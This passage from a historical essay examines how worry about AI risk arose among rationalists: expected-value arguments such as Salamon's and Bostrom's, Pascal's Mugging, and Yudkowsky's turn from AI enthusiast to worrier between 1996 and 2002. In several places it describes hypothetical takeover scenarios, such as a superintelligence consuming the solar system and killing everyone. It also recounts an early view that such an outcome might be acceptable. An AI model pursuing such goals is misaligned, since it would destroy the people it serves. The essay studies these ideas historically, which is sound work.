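or a bit over 7 percent. About 7 billion people were alive, so the work would save 0.0768 × 7 billion, or roughly 540 million lives, on average. Salamon also worked out a price, which a reader later quoted beneath a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011): $100 bought about 800 lives. Another reader replied that if this was true, their money would go to the institute.

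The two results are consistent if the work costs about $67 million in total and every dollar does equal good. On that assumption, the table shows the effect of changing only the last of the four guesses.

| Chance that current work is what saves people | Lives saved on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (Salamon's figure) | 540 million | $0.13 |
| 0.3% | 5.4 million | $12.50 |
| 0.003% | 54,000 | $1,250 |
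| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1,800 | $37,500 |

Around 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that mosquito nets saved a life for up to $1,600. At that price, AI work would still have looked slightly cheaper even if Salamon's last guess was 10,000 times too high. She told the audience that the bargain seemed robust, and that assuming slower AI development might make it ten times worse. But nobody could tell a 30 percent chance from a 0.003 percent chance, and at the lower figure the institute would have been only about as good as mosquito nets. A commenter on the LessWrong post complained about trusting an 80 percent figure "I made up in the shower". Salamon later said that she would no longer call any particular calculation robust, though she still thought the value of donating was high.

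A wide margin for error also doesn't help if the work does harm, because multiplying four positive numbers always gives a positive result. The reader who listed the inputs thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI would be conceptually clean, so that people could prove how it would behave, and a 60 percent chance that it would be messy and need experiments. The institute was working on the clean kind. If it also discouraged research on the messy kind, and AI turned out messy, donations could make the outcome worse.

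### Counting people who don't exist yet

Salamon's 7 billion covered only the living. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live if humanity spread into space. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, began with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. So

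10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ human lives at a time

If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer per second. Readers who doubt that a simulated person is a person can use Bostrom's more cautious figure. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster holds 10²³ people, and each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

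This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. If the future lasts T years, a delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by p gains a fraction p. The two are equal when

D = p × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for one billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonisation by 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion). Even a cut of one in a million would justify a delay of a thousand years. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

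The answer changes a great deal if only existing people count. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, a loss comparable in scale to those from world poverty and disease. Bostrom adds that some of these people might live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies, and that it would be rash to put the chance below 1 percent given forecasters' poor record. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want technology developed quickly, because people are dying of old age in the meantime. The same arithmetic can therefore support caution or speed, depending on whose lives are counted, and AI enthusiasts can use it as easily as pessimists.

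Bostrom's argument also concerns existential risk in general and doesn't account for how many people are already working on each danger. In *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, objected that most people in the community had followed Bostrom straight to the conclusion without checking what the world was neglecting. Yudkowsky agreed that this couldn't be right, since at some level of spending on existential risk, the next dollar should go to malaria instead. He had recently told his followers that, after a good fundraiser for MIRI, the next dollar would do more at the Center for Applied Rationality.

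### Pascal's Mugging

If large enough stakes can outweigh any doubt, a swindler only has to invent large stakes. Yudkowsky made this point in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), two years before Salamon's talk. The name refers to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. In Yudkowsky's version, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

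The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the threat still dominates the expected-value calculation under a common formal rule for assigning starting probabilities. The rule halves a claim's probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. A few symbols can describe 3^^^^3, so the number of victims grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his understanding of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI that followed the formula and couldn't dismiss the threat, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

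He considered giving a lower probability to any claim that involves a lot of computation. This defeats the mugger, but it also implies that distant galaxies are probably lights on a backdrop, which would take less computation. Some LessWrong readers preferred to cap value. For example, the value of n good lives could be 1 − 1/n², which never exceeds 1. Ten good lives for certain are then worth 0.99, while a 90 percent chance of trillions of good lives is worth only about 0.9, so someone following this rule would turn down a bet that most people would consider excellent. Philosophers have since proved that every solution to the problem has some consequence that is hard to accept.

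*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents the problem without magic. A stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint using only plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. If buying the pint had one chance in 10²⁰ of securing a future for 10²³ people, Bostrom's cautious figure, it would be worth a thousand lives in expectation. Someone who accepts Bostrom's stakes therefore needs another reason to work on AI rather than buy drinks for strangers, and the obvious one is that work on AI has more than a tiny chance of making a difference.

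### Karnofsky's adjustment

In August 2011 Karnofsky proposed a general remedy, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He treats an estimate as a noisy measurement. Donors already know roughly how much good charities tend to do, and they should combine this knowledge with the new estimate, giving less weight to whichever is less precise. If both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

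adjusted value = X × V / (V + E)

where X is how far the estimate exceeds the typical charity, V is the variance of charities' real value (a measure of how much they differ), and E is the variance of the error in the estimate.

If the prior variance V is 1, an estimate of 10 with an error variance E of 1 shrinks to 5, which is still very good. But guesses tend to get rougher as they get larger. If the typical error is as big as the estimate X, so that E = X², an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim is worth less, so the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people.

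The weak point is the bell curve, which makes extremely good opportunities almost impossible by assumption. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with this kind of assumption in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Someone who gives a minute enough probability to every claim of enormous impact would have to keep disbelieving the stranger even after a snap of the fingers made a giant silhouette appear. Karnofsky did not think a low starting probability had to be so hard to overcome. If somebody picks a whole number at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, any particular number is extremely unlikely, yet a listener will believe the result on hearing it. He also said his starting assumption was about how actions compare with one another, not about how many lives a single event can save. Helping one person may lead to others being helped, so people who compare a long shot with an ordinary charity may underestimate the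 charity as well as overestimate the long shot.

Karnofsky thought the adjustment ruled out charities that had no strong argument for their own effectiveness, but not all work on existential risk. In May 2012, he argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that the institute was one of those charities. One of his objections was that it might be preparing for the wrong kind of AI, because AI might take the form of a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it. He also doubted that the institute's staff were the right people for the job. Yudkowsky answered that a tool's plans could still be dangerous if people followed plans they couldn't check. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, conceded some of the criticisms of how it was run.

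The critique disputed Salamon's inputs, particularly the 30 percent, but not the size of the stakes. By 2014 Karnofsky was saying that existential risks had far too little funding and were a great opportunity, though he still objected to the way people argued for working on them.

### Did early advocates think disaster was likely?

Karnofsky's complaint came from conversations with the institute's supporters. When he explained why the organisation didn't impress him, they would answer "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", ending the discussion. Muehlhauser had found at least one donor who gave because of Salamon's calculation, though Yudkowsky recalled that Salamon had meant it as a lower bound. Karnofsky also noticed people going from "I have no idea whether this will happen" to "so the chance must be at least one in a thousand", which he considered absurd. Yudkowsky said he had tried to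 explain to people what was wrong with that inference.

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked who all these believers in Pascal's Mugging were, since he had invented the term to describe a fallacy. He thought that arguing from an arbitrarily small probability was bad reasoning because no evidence could ever count against it, and that there were dangers of at least medium probability to work on instead. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, from the same year, he wrote that people who plan their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certainly doomed in practice. He eventually wrote "PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS" three times in one comment.

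Yudkowsky held this position before he answered Karnofsky. He had published "The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy" in March 2009, and other texts from that year support him. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her other talk at the 2009 summit, Salamon argued that practically any sufficiently powerful AI would destroy humanity unless somebody had specifically designed it not to. Her four numbers also imply that disaster is fairly likely. With an 80 percent chance of AI, an 80 percent chance that it kills everyone without safeguards and a 60 percent chance that there are none, the probability of disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 38 percent. In a sceptical live report for The New Atlantis (2009), the reporter guessed that the 7 percent was the chance of the world ending, when it was the chance that the institute's work would save it. The mistake made disaster seem much less likely than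 Salamon thought it was.

The very small probabilities in these arguments describe one donor's contribution. Eight lives per dollar, out of 7 billion, is about a one in a billion chance of preventing extinction per dollar. One LessWrong reader who defended the figure calculated that doubling the institute's budget for a year would then have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, which didn't seem crazy to them. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares such chances to voting. In an election with more than ten million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote may be below one in a million, yet many sensible people vote because the result affects everyone. Voting is a counterexample to the charge that small chances are always a swindle, but it doesn't show that the 1 in 2,000 was right. Past elections give some idea of how often one vote decides the result, and there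 was no such record for institutes trying to prevent the end of the world.

Bostrom's paper is the main exception. He wrote that even the slightest effect on the chance of settling the galaxies would outweigh any effect on how soon it happens, and this argument works however unlikely disaster is. Some supporters clearly reasoned the same way. But Yudkowsky and Salamon, who did most to spread the worry about AI, thought disaster was likely unless people prevented it. People who worry about AI today mostly agree that the chance isn't tiny. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, they give figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and nobody puts it as low as one in a sextillion.

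Expected-value reasoning explains less about the founders than its reputation suggests. Someone who thinks there is a 38 percent chance that AI will kill everyone doesn't need an expected-value calculation to be alarmed, since wanting to stay alive is enough. The calculation also takes the 38 percent as an input, so it can't explain where that belief came from. It better explains why people who already held the belief, or half held it, gave money to a small institute with uncertain prospects instead of buying mosquito nets. Even then, personal contact could come before any calculation. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk on estimating the risk for oneself, recalls arriving in America in 2008 and staying with Salamon, then a stranger, who said to drop everything else and work on AI risk.

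### Putting numbers on things that have never happened

The habit of thinking in expected values may have mattered more at an earlier point, when people decided whether an AI catastrophe could be given a probability at all. Rationalists treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they are as willing to give one for the first superhuman machine as for rain tomorrow. They check their estimates against what happens. About seven in ten of the things a person calls 70 percent likely should occur. In their view, people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, because a researcher who carries on as before is acting as though the risk were small.

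Rationalists often say that machine-learning researchers are more conservative than they are. On this account, many researchers want direct evidence before they accept a dramatic conclusion, and distrust long chains of abstract argument. When they meet an argument that AI could cause extinction, they ignore the conclusion rather than give it a low probability. In a mid-2022 survey of people who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. Rationalists wondered why a field with such opinions seemed so relaxed. One reply was that only about 17 percent of those invited had answered, and that respondents may have given a probability only because they were asked for one, without ever using it to decide anything. If so, rationalists differed more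 in their willingness to act on the probability than in the probability itself, and that willingness is hard to distinguish from taking ideas seriously.

Yudkowsky argued as early as 2001 that "conservative" can mean two different things. Planners making a conservative forecast of a toll bridge's income assume that half as many drivers will come as expected, while engineers making a conservative design for the bridge assume that ten times as many will come, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who predicts modest progress in AI is conservative in the planners' sense but could still be reckless in the engineers' sense. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on safety. Engineers don't build every bridge to carry tanks, and they need some idea of how likely tanks are to decide which bridges should carry them.

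Karnofsky took a position between the two. In the 2014 conversation he expected advanced AI to arrive at some point and wanted to look into its risks, but he thought people had been very bad at foreseeing where civilisation was heading and good at simply doing useful things. He preferred to spread money over several causes that would be worthwhile under many assumptions, rather than put everything into the one with the highest estimated value. Muehlhauser and colleagues agreed that their main disagreement with him was over how much anyone could work out about the future. Yudkowsky expected civilisation to reach the stars through something strange, such as self-improving AI, that past trends would not predict.

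Yudkowsky's warning example was nuclear fission. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged Enrico Fermi to take the possibility of a chain reaction seriously, but Fermi called it remote. When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent was not remote if they might die of it. Putting a number on the risk made it much harder to dismiss. A LessWrong reader defended Fermi's doubts, pointing out that ordinary matter is stable and that the Earth had not already exploded in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky also chose the example knowing how it turned out, and nobody has kept a list of the ten percent chances other physicists raised that came to nothing.

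## What documents from 1996 to 2012 show about how the worry began

When Yudkowsky first wrote about AI, he wanted to build a superhuman mind soon and wasn't worried about it. Many of his messages and essays from those years survive, so one can compare them with the story he told in a 2008 series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias. The comparison is useful because he seems to have had most of the five traits while he was still an enthusiast, and a trait that stayed the same can't by itself explain why he changed his mind.

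### The enthusiast, 1996 to 1999

Yudkowsky (1996) was 17 when he announced two essays in *Sites*, a message to the Extropian mailing list. He thought they would interest everyone on Earth. One was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence. The other, "Staring into the Singularity", offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Twelve years later Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed the argument behind the hurry as it stood in 1997. He had started by admitting that he didn't know whether life has a meaning. If it has none, every outcome is worth the same, so nothing anyone does matters and the possibility drops out of the calculation. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, and people need a superintelligence to find it for them. With p for the probability that life has a meaning,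 and G for what a superintelligence would gain by finding it,

value of building it − value of not building it = p × G + (1 − p) × 0

This is positive however small p is. The same argument was the reply to the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. By that reasoning, either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do and the objection had no force.

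Yudkowsky said in 2008 that he couldn't count the flaws in the argument. The main one was that he had assumed, without noticing, that a conclusion every possible mind would have to act on is what people mean by "right". He also warned that he didn't trust his memory of how its parts had fitted together. At least one other person had come up with the argument independently. A reader who came across his website in 2001 remembered using much the same reasoning on a roommate in 1994.

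*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), addressed to the Extropians in September 1998, supports the memoir and adds to it. Yudkowsky was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race. He argued that humanity would die out sooner or later anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment would hardly change whether the probabilities of these outcomes were 0 or 90 percent.

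By the age of 18 he had already publicly described the outcome that later frightened him, in which AI kills everybody, but he didn't think it would be a waste. Anyone who traces the worry to the insight that AI could do this has to explain why he was so cheerful about it in 1998.

He also feared in those years that nanotechnological weapons could wipe out humanity. He recalled in 2008 that he had wanted superintelligence to arrive before those weapons did. At the time he saw AI as a remedy for existential risk, and it only later became his main example of one.

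The next step was to find people and money. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. He later added a note explaining that much of the plan became obsolete when the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. The institute therefore began as a project to build superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky has since confirmed that its main financial supporter first funded it for that purpose.

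### A loose end in 2000

By his later account, Yudkowsky started to change his mind in 2000, when a small question occurred to him. Might some people want an AI to do certain things, such as not kill them, even if life had no meaning? If so, the zero in his calculation was wrong. Suppose people's survival is worth V to them whatever philosophers discover, and that an AI which finds no meaning in life kills them all. Then

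value of building it − value of not building it = p × G − (1 − p) × V

If G and V are equal, building the AI is now a bad bet whenever p is below one half.

He could have dropped the question. Other people who hoped to build AI later gave him plenty of excuses to, such as that the problem was too hard or that humanity might destroy itself while they worked on it. He says he kept going for two reasons. He was a perfectionist who wanted his theory of morality to have no holes, and he felt that people who had donated out of altruism, such as the institute's backer Brian Atkins, should never have cause to regret it.

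In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls these reasons unimportant except as a lesson in the value of perfectionism. The important change was that he now spent his working days on the technical problem of giving an AI a morality, and got better at it with practice. He still thought of this work as a contingency plan for the unlikely case that a superintelligence couldn't work out what was right by itself.

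In June 2001, Yudkowsky was worried enough about AI to publish a book-length design for a safe one, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, but he still wanted someone to build it. He wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that the consequences of failure could be arbitrarily bad (Yudkowsky, 2001). He advised designers not to count on being able to restrain an AI by force. In the list of policies at the end, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) and a plus sign beside selective support for the right projects.

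In one passage from 2001, Yudkowsky describes an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing material to do it, killing everyone. This later became a standard illustration of the danger, but at the time he treated it as a sceptic's objection and thought such stories came mostly from imagining that an AI would behave like a person. He answered that everyone who hears the story recognises the result as unfriendly, so one might be able to build the same understanding into the AI.

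In March 2002 Bostrom told almost the same story as a straightforward warning. In his paper on existential risks, he gave the example of a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to answer a mathematical question, and kills the person who asked it. He also listed nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroid impacts.

It isn't clear whether Bostrom influenced Yudkowsky or the reverse. One LessWrong commenter later credited Bostrom, not Yudkowsky, with inventing the concept of Friendly AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper can't have been Yudkowsky's source, since *Creating Friendly AI* came out nine months earlier, but the two moved in the same futurist circles and could easily have picked up ideas from each other in conversation. Bostrom was a trained academic who stated the danger plainly while Yudkowsky, by his own account, was still hedging. The worry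 had at least two early advocates, which makes it harder to attribute to one person's peculiarities.

### The break in 2002

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, says that if he had to pick the moment when he saw his mistake, it would be when he understood what he calls an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. In 2002 he had been comparing two examples, natural selection and human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, a correspondent, had pointed out that his plans for an AI looked suspiciously like a human mind, and Yudkowsky had replied that anything more alien would be too difficult to build. Then, for a science-fiction story he was writing, he imagined a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought behind it. This third example helped him see what all three had in common.

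An AI, on this view, has a model that predicts what each possible action would lead to and a function that ranks the results. It takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked result. Its builder can put in any ranking, and the AI will pursue the top result just as efficiently whether or not that result is good. When Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone to no benefit, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

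This explains the 1998 message. He could accept the end of humanity then because he believed that something greater would follow. He stopped believing this in 2002, when he gave up the factual premise that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be moral. He seems to have been about as willing to follow an argument to its conclusion before the change as after it.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the practical consequences to late 2002, when he realised that he had to stop and say that he wasn't ready to write code and didn't know how to build a safe AI. He writes that he had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but had never really believed that the future could go wrong. Now he understood that he could follow the rules of science, be a nice person, run the best project in the world, and still get everyone killed.

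| Written | Text | Yudkowsky's view of superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Message to the Extropian list | Get there as fast as possible |
| September 1998 | Message to the Extropian list | It will be ethical, and may kill everyone |
| 1999 to 2000 | *The Plan to Singularity* | Set up an institution to reach it |
| June 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Failure could be disastrous, so design it carefully |
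| September 2008 | Autobiographical posts (memoir) | The 1997 design would have killed everyone for nothing |

The first four texts date from the time they describe, but the evidence for the break in 2002 comes almost entirely from the last, Yudkowsky's later posts. He wrote them to teach readers how to think and drew a lesson from each episode, so he had a reason to make the story tidy. He admits that he couldn't bear to reread his old writing, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even which year they happened in.

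A commenter who remembered that period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier, and recalled feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared. If that memory is right, the commenter was worried about AI while Yudkowsky was still in a hurry to build it. Yudkowsky may not have been the first person in his circle to see the problem, though he was the one who had an institute.

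Two texts written closer to the events help a little. In a message from 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, and offered his old ideas to anyone who could put up at least a hundred million dollars a year. He wrote that nobody was paying for that kind of work, while computers kept getting faster. The reader couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of heart. In an SL4 thread on the economic impact of AI, Yudkowsky (2004) warned that people's thinking drifts towards the questions others keep pressing on them, even when those are the wrong questions. He gave his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a possible example. This is a more social explanation than the one he gave in 2008, though both could be true.

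### The Extropians and SL4

Later histories tend to start with the Extropians, as Jon Evans did in *Extropia's Children*, a 2022 series of essays whose title makes the rationalists their descendants. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* recommends the series for its account of who knew whom and where the ideas came from. The archives support the personal connection, since Yudkowsky was posting to the Extropian list by 1996. But Yudkowsky, the most important figure in this history, did not get his fear of AI there. He preached enthusiasm to the Extropians, and his fear dates from after he had started SL4.

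People argued on the SL4 mailing list over whether AI would be dangerous by default, and opinions differ on how good the arguments were. In 2019, a commenter under Aaronson's book review recalled the list with horror and compared it to cavemen debating whether to reach the moon by slingshot or catapult. The commenter also claims to be a genius and thinks almost no one in the community measures up, so the comparison is probably too harsh, though nobody on SL4 knew how a general AI would work.

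*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a more careful critic's review of his forecasting record, makes a related point. Part of the early case for worry was that AI would far surpass human ability very quickly once it got close. The critic thinks it would have been unreasonable to be very confident of this in the early or mid-2000s, because its supporters had left many possible counterarguments unanswered. When other people later published some of them, a number of those supporters moved towards expecting a slower change. People who worried early were therefore acting on an unfinished argument, which could reflect either taking ideas seriously or trusting Yudkowsky.

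### The traits at the turning point

Taking ideas seriously magnified both Yudkowsky's mistake and his later correction. When he read the novelist Vernor Vinge on the Singularity, he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life, and by 1998 the same habit had led him to accept everyone's death. But the habit was incomplete. According to the summary of his posts in *Rationality Reading Group* (2016), his skill at defeating other people's ideas led him to believe his own must be correct.

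The 1997 argument used an explicit expected-utility calculation to support building AI. The calculation was fairly careful, but one of its inputs was wrong. He found the error by wondering what people would actually want, not by calculating better.

His account of embarrassment doesn't fit the usual story. He seemed hard to embarrass. In 1998 he told a public mailing list that human extinction might be acceptable, and around 2000 he tried to live as if the whole world could hear his thoughts. But he admits that a fear of losing status helped to keep him from stopping. People who wanted to build AI respected those who had code, or who at least said they could write it once they had funding. Anyone who admitted to not being ready would see their status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". He blames both his fear of how others would react and his having absorbed the same attitude. The standards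 of the few people who shared his ambition bothered him and delayed his worry, though ridicule from the general public doesn't seem to have bothered him.

A plot device from science fiction set off his insight in 2002, but science fiction had also fed his earlier enthusiasm. He doesn't mention autism in explaining why he changed his mind, and it wouldn't account for the change, because if he were autistic, he would have been equally autistic in 1998.

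The traits could still have been necessary. Someone who took the Singularity less seriously would have had no institute to redirect and no reason to spend six years on the subject. But when Yudkowsky explains why he saw the problem and other AI builders didn't, he mostly cites perfectionism, a duty to his donors and the effect of working on the details every day, none of which is among the five traits. The daily work may be a better explanation than perfectionism, which is a fault people don't mind admitting to. Very few people in 2001 had a job that let them spend all day thinking about how to give an AI a morality.

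### How the worry spread

After 2002, people who came to Yudkowsky for the exciting idea also heard his warning about AI risk. In 2003 he spoke at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and the Singularity Institute published an edited version of the talk as "Why We Need Friendly AI". The Singularity Institute reported that its funding doubled every year in its first few years. It later held the Singularity Summits and took on visiting fellows, some of whom soon began warning about AI risk themselves. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, had three visiting fellows among its co-authors: Carl Shulman, Steven Kaas and Tom McCabe.

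In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, what the institute had produced that was likely to be useful. Tallinn didn't know much about its research, but he thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place. He said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he had found that AI developers often weren't aware of it. He also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that people in the field should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

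Tallinn was a successful programmer and clearly open to strange ideas, but he didn't arrive at the worry by himself. His traits may explain why he listened to people who already had it, but his testimony is good evidence that he began to worry only after he met them.

The Sequences reached many more people than the summits or the fellowships. According to LessWrong's own history, Yudkowsky turned to teaching reasoning partly to find and train researchers. He was open about this connection. In his 2009 essay "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", he argued that some causes, including the Singularity Institute, gain when people become more rational, because seeing their point takes a little more rationality than usual. Readers had already been guessing at his motives. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one suddenly concluded that the blog must be Yudkowsky's way of enhancing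 human intelligence, now that nobody would fund biological enhancement. Another had made a similar suggestion six weeks earlier and reported that Yudkowsky had denied it.

Yudkowsky gave another purpose for his posts in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he described them as the letter he wished he could have written to himself. At 17 he was a clever technophile who loved science fiction, enjoyed arguing and was prepared to rearrange his life around an idea. Essays written for such a reader will mostly attract similar people. Several of the traits could therefore be common among LessWrong's members because its founder was writing to a younger version of himself, even if none of them makes anybody more likely to worry about AI.

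### Would they have feared asteroids?

In August 2012 a LessWrong user called aaronsw raised the issue directly in a post titled "A cynical explanation for why rationalists worry about FAI" (Friendly AI). This was almost certainly Aaron Swartz, the programmer and campaigner for open access to information, who died the following January. The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's newspaper, gives his Wikipedia username as Aaronsw, and LessWrong members remembered his posts and called him one of their own in *Farewell Aaron Swartz (1986-2013)*.

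A friend had asked Swartz whether it was a coincidence that so many LessWrong members cared about Friendly AI, and whether they would all be working on asteroids if Yudkowsky had been obsessed with saving the world from those instead. Swartz allowed that rationality might simply lead people to AI, but he noticed that AI especially attracted people who like to sit and think. He argued that stopping an asteroid requires building and testing things, whereas they could save the world from AI just by thinking. The institute taught that nobody should try to build an AI until someone had solved the theoretical problems. Swartz said this wasn't proof of anything, but he found it suspicious that people who loved ideas had concluded that they could save humanity by coming up with ideas.

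Swartz and his friend gave different explanations. The friend's question implies that members would have followed Yudkowsky to any subject. If AI has a special appeal for armchair thinkers, as Swartz argued, then asteroids wouldn't have caught on nearly as well, and the friend's suggestion is at least partly wrong. Swartz's explanation is closer to a sixth trait, a taste for abstract problems, which determines who stays once the founder has picked a subject.

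Some replies defended the worry on its merits. One reader pointed out that asteroids big enough to cause mass extinctions hit the Earth very rarely, so a group of careful thinkers would have had good reason to ignore a founder obsessed with them. Several people objected to the idea that Friendly AI was easy. One brought up Löb's theorem, a result in logic that makes it hard for a system to prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy, and invited Swartz to solve the problem from bed. That shows the work is difficult, but it doesn't answer Swartz's point about what sort of work it was, because people can do difficult mathematics in bed.

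Other readers looked for a better cynical explanation. One suggested that people show how much they care by caring about far-out things. Another answered that caring about puppies and soup kitchens would earn them much more respect from the neighbours, and someone replied that this depends on whom they want to impress. A third complained that such an argument would explain any worry in any group. This reader's best guess was that the worry began because Yudkowsky, who had the highest status on the site, worried about AI. By 2012 other respected members shared his concern, so newcomers who took it up were conforming to a group rather than copying him alone.

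Another commenter thought the members' views on physics showed something similar. In a 2011 survey, 56.5 percent of them had agreed with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had argued for it at length in the Sequences. The commenter hoped the next survey would ask how many members could solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics for a hydrogen atom. Someone else replied that almost exactly the same percentage of cosmologists and other physicists had agreed with many-worlds in a poll. Members may well have taken this opinion from Yudkowsky, but many experts held it too.

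A follow-up post, *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)*, offered similarly cynical explanations for the views of the institute's critics. There were many critics, but few agreed on what the institute should do instead. Their suggestions included computer security, better laws and institutions, uploading human minds into computers, and forgetting about the Singularity. People can always find an unflattering motive for an opinion, so finding one for those who worried about AI is weak evidence that they were wrong or that the motive caused their worry.

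One reader's reply was more informative because it described what had actually happened. This reader wouldn't have listened to Yudkowsky if he hadn't been talking about AI, but knew that others had found him in other ways, such as through his Harry Potter fan fiction. The answer to the asteroid question therefore depends on what drew each member. People who came for AI would never have joined a group focused on asteroids, but people who came for the fan fiction, and only later learned that they ought to fear AI, might have learned to fear asteroids.

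Yudkowsky's reversal is about as close as anyone can get to an experimental test of the traits' role. He first told his followers to hurry, and the institute's main financial supporter gave money on that understanding. When he decided that safety had to come first, he told the supporter so, and he kept his job. Largely the same audience, presumably with the same traits, now supported an institute with nearly the opposite message. The test isn't clean, because Yudkowsky gave people new arguments along with the new conclusion. Also, at least one of them, the commenter who was relieved by *Creating Friendly AI*, seems to have reached that conclusion before he did.

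## Science fiction in the early record and in experiments

People credit science fiction with two opposite effects on concern about AI. Novels and films may have made the danger easier to imagine, but they may also have made it sound childish, leading people to associate it with film robots and dismiss it. If they affected different people differently, science fiction would help to explain why the concern stayed within a small group for so long.

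### Vernor Vinge

The best-documented influence is Vernor Vinge, a novelist who also worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University. According to Elon University's record of a 1995 interview in *Wired*, the magazine described him as a cult figure among internet veterans and science-fiction fans because of his 1981 story "True Names". Vinge first wrote about the Singularity in print in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, not in a story, according to his own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.

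Vinge made the full case ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that if people could build a machine as intelligent as a human, they could soon build a more intelligent one, which would then design still better machines faster than people could.

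I. J. Good, a British mathematician, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In this case, at least, Good had published the idea of runaway machine intelligence before he worked on the film.

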